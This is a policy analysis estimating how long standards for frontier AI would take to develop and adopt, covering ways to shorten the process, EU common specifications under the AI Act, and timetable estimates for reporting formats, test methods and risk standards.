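Roberts and Ziosi do not present their case study as representative of all AI standards. Their findings on speed and incentives generalize best, because models change just as quickly whether a standard addresses bias or bioweapons, and both kinds of harm fall largely on people other than the developer.

Their doubts about values apply less to frontier AI. One interviewee said that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. Under that rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Countries disagree much less about whether an AI system should help someone start an epidemic, but they may still disagree about how small the chance must be and how much delay to accept to make it that small.

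Evidence about catastrophic risk is scarcer than evidence about bias. An auditor can compare thousands of hiring decisions to see how often a system favours one group, but no comparable set of catastrophes exists. The measurement problem is therefore worse than the one the interviewees described.

The biggest difference is in the harm that waiting can do. When a committee leaves bias to others until the field has settled, some people unfairly lose jobs or loans, and courts can compensate at least part of the damage. With a catastrophic risk, the argument may not be settled until the event the standard was supposed to prevent has happened. It therefore makes sense to keep fast-changing tests out of a slow standard, as Roberts and Ziosi advise, but it is dangerous to leave the newest work to partners without making sure that someone has taken it on.

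## What could shorten the work, and how long would a frontier AI standard then take?

Most proposals for faster standards shorten only one part of the time: evidence, agreement, procedure or adoption.

### Paid drafters and funded seats

A full-time editor can do 20 working days of drafting in four weeks, but a volunteer who can spare half a day a week needs 40 weeks. Paid drafters would therefore shorten agreement time wherever the experts know roughly what they want but nobody has written it down. The best evidence is NIST's cybersecurity framework, for which agency staff produced a full draft in six and a half months. But whoever pays the drafters gains influence, because everyone else has to argue against the first version of a clause.

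Funding seats for unions, consumer groups and small firms makes a standard fairer, but there is little evidence that it shortens the work. These groups could follow a whole project and object while a clause is still easy to change, which might prevent some late disputes but could also start others. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, says that nobody in standards work has seen a committee as large or as inclusive as JTC 21. Its hundreds of experts, from 35 countries, have argued about working methods and who may take part.

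The groups that would fill those seats mostly worry that faster work will exclude them. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, wants faster procedures only if they stay as inclusive and transparent as they are now, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants who check drafts against EU law. That could shorten the process, since the revision of ISO 10218 spent months waiting for such a consultant.

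### A complete draft from outside the committee

ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that many proposals for new standards now arrive with a preliminary draft, as NIST intends with its zero drafts. It says development has become faster but gives no figures. JTC 1 also lets 18 approved organisations submit finished specifications for adoption as full international standards, through what it calls its PAS process. The World Wide Web Consortium has used this process for several specifications essential to the web.

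Those specifications were already in wide use, so companies had little left to fight over. A draft that sets a limit on dangerous capabilities would not already be in wide use. The American robot committee also gave ISO a finished text, but the experts still spent ten years revising it. An outside draft saves writing time but doesn't settle the disagreements.

The committee also starts from choices the draft's author has already made. For frontier AI, the obvious author would be an association of developers, which could leave out requirements its members would find expensive. Delegates would need time to notice the gaps, and those at the Office Open XML meeting did not have enough.

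### Texts that expire and texts that keep changing

A provisional text lets people start using the settled parts while the committee argues about the rest. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that such documents could help companies show conformity, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

The expiry date matters more for AI than it did for cars. An ISO PAS can last six years, and a developer that releases a frontier model every four months would go through 18 models in that time. An 18-month limit would keep the committee under pressure to finish a replacement. But if the committee missed the deadline, companies that had built their testing around the specification would have nothing to follow.

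Under continuous maintenance, a committee keeps the core of a standard fixed and revises single clauses as they go out of date. This would not speed up the first edition, but it could spare users a wait like the nearly 17 years between the second and third editions of IEC 61508. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI documentation. Each system would come with a machine-readable file, issued in numbered versions. The file would record, for example, the energy used in the final training run, with optional fields for earlier experiments. A committee could add a field for a newly discovered hazard without reopening the others.

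Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A US executive order and government purchasing rules made these lists a practical requirement for suppliers, without a treaty.

Continuous maintenance fits badly with European law, because the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard. If a committee updated its test methods every quarter and citation took 14 months, the average for 2024, the cited version would be four or five updates behind by the time it had legal effect. Frequent changes also burden small firms, which have fewer people to track them.

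### AI tools for drafting and sorting comments

If AI tools halved the 48 weeks that secretariats and offices can spend compiling comments and preparing texts, a slow project would finish about five and a half months earlier. On the default schedule, which already assumes that the offices act immediately, the tools would save almost no time.

The most obvious use of software is sorting comments. It could group duplicates and suggest wording that satisfies several comments at once, but people would still have to decide. Ecma had already grouped the comments on Office Open XML, and the delegates still didn't have enough meeting days to discuss most of the responses.

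There is little evidence so far of what such tools achieve. JTC 1 says its experts have taken part in trials of ISO's IT tools, but not whether the tools used AI or how much time they saved. It also expects standards to include more software code and machine-readable identifiers, but warns that this will take time.

AI could also add to the work. A company could use it to generate hundreds of plausible comments in an afternoon, and the committee would have to answer each one. Members may distrust an AI-written summary of objections to a frontier AI standard if the model came from a developer the standard covers.

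### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission adopts itself, without a standards committee. They shorten the time to agreement because the Commission can end the argument, much as a neutral party does in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt common specifications under two conditions. The Commission must have requested a harmonised standard and not received a suitable one, for instance because the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline. It must also not have cited a standard on the subject, nor expect to within a reasonable period. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would with a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.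 Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the specifications.

For high-risk systems, JTC 21's missed deadlines appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to judge, since CEN and CENELEC forecast that two of the missing standards will appear in the first half of 2027. Article 41 also covers the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, but the Commission has not requested any standards for those duties. The Commission would have to request standards, and that request would have to fail, before it could use this power for frontier AI.

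Europe would give up broad agreement, and perhaps compatibility with the rest of the world. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) says in *Common Specifications* that copyright is still unresolved. This could matter if the Commission wanted to reuse an unfinished draft that belongs to the standards bodies. The board also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

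Both changes are under way. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) concerns common specifications for machinery, batteries, protective equipment and other products. A European Parliament summary describes common specifications for gas appliances as a last resort for urgent concerns and says the power to adopt them should end when the revised standardisation law takes effect.

The Commission proposed that revised law on 6 October 2026. It would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, clarify common specifications as a fallback, and allow more use of outside specifications. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. A new Expert Centre would provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach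 (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which supports open source software, and says the current law has struggled to adapt to fast-moving technology. Small firms are warier, and in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three business groups support the aims but ask for stronger representation.

The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. CEN and CENELEC's figures for 2024 add up to 4.3 years from the start of drafting to citation, so the Commission is probably counting from an earlier point or including other standards. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law. The law postponing the AI Act's duties took eight months from proposal to publication, with a deadline approaching. At that pace, the new law would be published in June 2027.

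### Three timetables

The tables below give rough estimates in months, made by adding up figures from past episodes. No standards body has endorsed them. Unless a cell names another episode, procedure takes 6, 10 or 23 months, which are the shortest, default and slowest schedules that ISO and IEC allow. Adoption takes 4 months (the citation of EN 18286), 14 months (the 2024 average) or 19 months (ISO 10218). The estimates assume that work starts in January 2027.

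A common format for incident reports and model documentation should be the easiest of the three, because companies already write both.

| Part | Favourable | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0 (UL 2272) | 4 (NIST's survey for its cybersecurity framework) | 16 (NIST's documentation draft) |
| Agreement | 7, with procedure (BSI's first guide to ISO/PAS 45005) | 6 (NIST framework, full draft to final text) | 18 (the same, plus a year's dispute like the one over ISO/IEC 42001) |
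| Procedure | Included above | 10 | 23 |
| Adoption | 1 (the CPSC's letter on hoverboards) | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 8 | 34 | 76 |
| In use | September 2027 | November 2029 | May 2033 |

The next table covers a method of testing one dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. The method would specify how to run the test but not which result is acceptable.

| Part | Favourable | Typical | Slow |
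|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 (METR's new tasks, January to November 2026) | 36 (finding a method for IEC 61508) | 50 (pain measurements for ISO/TS 15066) |
| Agreement | 6 (NIST framework) | 14, with procedure (ISO/TS 15066) | 18 (as for the reporting format) |
| Procedure | 6 | Included above | 23 |
| Adoption | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 26 | 64 | 110 |
| In use | March 2029 | May 2032 | March 2036 |

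A full international risk standard would also have to say how much risk is too much.

| Part | Favourable | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 36 (IEC 61508) | 50 (ISO/TS 15066) | 92 (post-quantum cryptography) |
| Agreement | 14, with procedure (ISO/TS 15066) | 48 (ISO 10218, without the pandemic year) | 96, with procedure (IEC 61508) |
| Procedure | Included above | 10 | Included above |
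| Adoption | 4 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 54 | 122 | 207 |
| In use | July 2031 | March 2037 | April 2044 |

The slow columns assume that everything goes badly at once, so they are close to a worst case. Some months may also be counted twice, because the agreement time for ISO 10218 includes votes on two drafts. On the other hand, even the favourable case for the risk standard assumes that researchers find a way to use test scores to estimate the chance of serious harm, and they may not find one.

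Faveri and colleagues set out a more optimistic roadmap for governments, but with a similar order. It puts early standardisation in the first 18 months, verification systems in months 24 to 48, and expansion across borders in months 36 to 60.

### What moves the estimates most

The main uncertainty for the reporting format is whether anyone with authority will ask for it. If a regulator required the format within a month of publication, as the CPSC did with UL's hoverboard rules, the estimated time in the typical case would fall from 34 months to 21.

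Developing a test and gathering evidence that it works accounts for 40 of the 84 months between the favourable and slow cases for the test method. Paid researchers and access to unreleased models could shorten this stage, whereas a faster vote would save little time.

For the risk standard, the time needed to reach agreement accounts for most of the difference between the favourable and typical cases. If governments set the threshold themselves and left the committee only the technical details, agreement might take six months instead of 48, and the typical total would fall to 80 months. Forty-eight months of argument plus ten months of procedure would also exceed the 36-month limit in ISO's new rules, even with a one-year extension, so the committee would have to settle part of the dispute before it registered the project.

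### Against the calendar

The AI Act's postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They cover high-risk systems, not frontier models as such, but they show how long a legislature considers it reasonable to wait. Only the favourable case for the reporting format meets either date. The typical case with quick adoption would miss the August 2028 date by about two months, and the test method would miss it by seven months even if all went well.

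Legislators can move such dates, though companies may not know until very late. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

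Developers will keep releasing new models while committees write standards. A developer that releases one every four months would release two before the reporting format was finished in the favourable case, and eight in the typical case. In the typical case, it would release 16 before the test method was finished and 30 before the risk standard was. A test designed for the first model probably would not suit the thirtieth, though a reporting format still could.

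### Is AI too different from robots?

An optimist could argue that a frontier AI standard need not take as long as the robot and electronics standards did, because AI companies have far more money than robot makers had, governments treat the subject as urgent, and only a few developers build frontier models. Appointed experts, writing for a small group of companies, finished the EU code of practice in nine months.

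But the code let each company set its own acceptable level of risk, and agreeing on that level is what would take a committee longest. JTC 21 had urgency and hundreds of experts, yet most of its standards are still unfinished. Having few developers also makes each one harder to overrule, because a committee can hardly claim consensus if one of the three or four leading companies is opposed. Even if the optimist is right and AI's advantages halve both the time needed to gather evidence and the time needed to reach agreement, the typical test method would arrive in April 2030 and the typical risk standard in February 2033.

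The comparison may be too optimistic, because no country thought its place in the world depended on the rules for robot fences. When the Commission proposed its new law, its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". Governments that believe this have a reason to block a rival's text. Simcoe found that commercial stakes also slowed committees working on internet standards. If these pressures doubled the time needed to reach agreement, the typical risk standard would arrive in 2041, and Europe, the United States and China would probably have written separate ones long before then.

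Both objections may be right about different parts of the work. Money and urgency mostly shorten the time needed to gather evidence, while rivalry lengthens the time needed to reach agreement. The test method could therefore be finished earlier than the typical estimate, and the risk standard later. Rivalry affects the reporting format least, because the format does not stop anyone from releasing a model.
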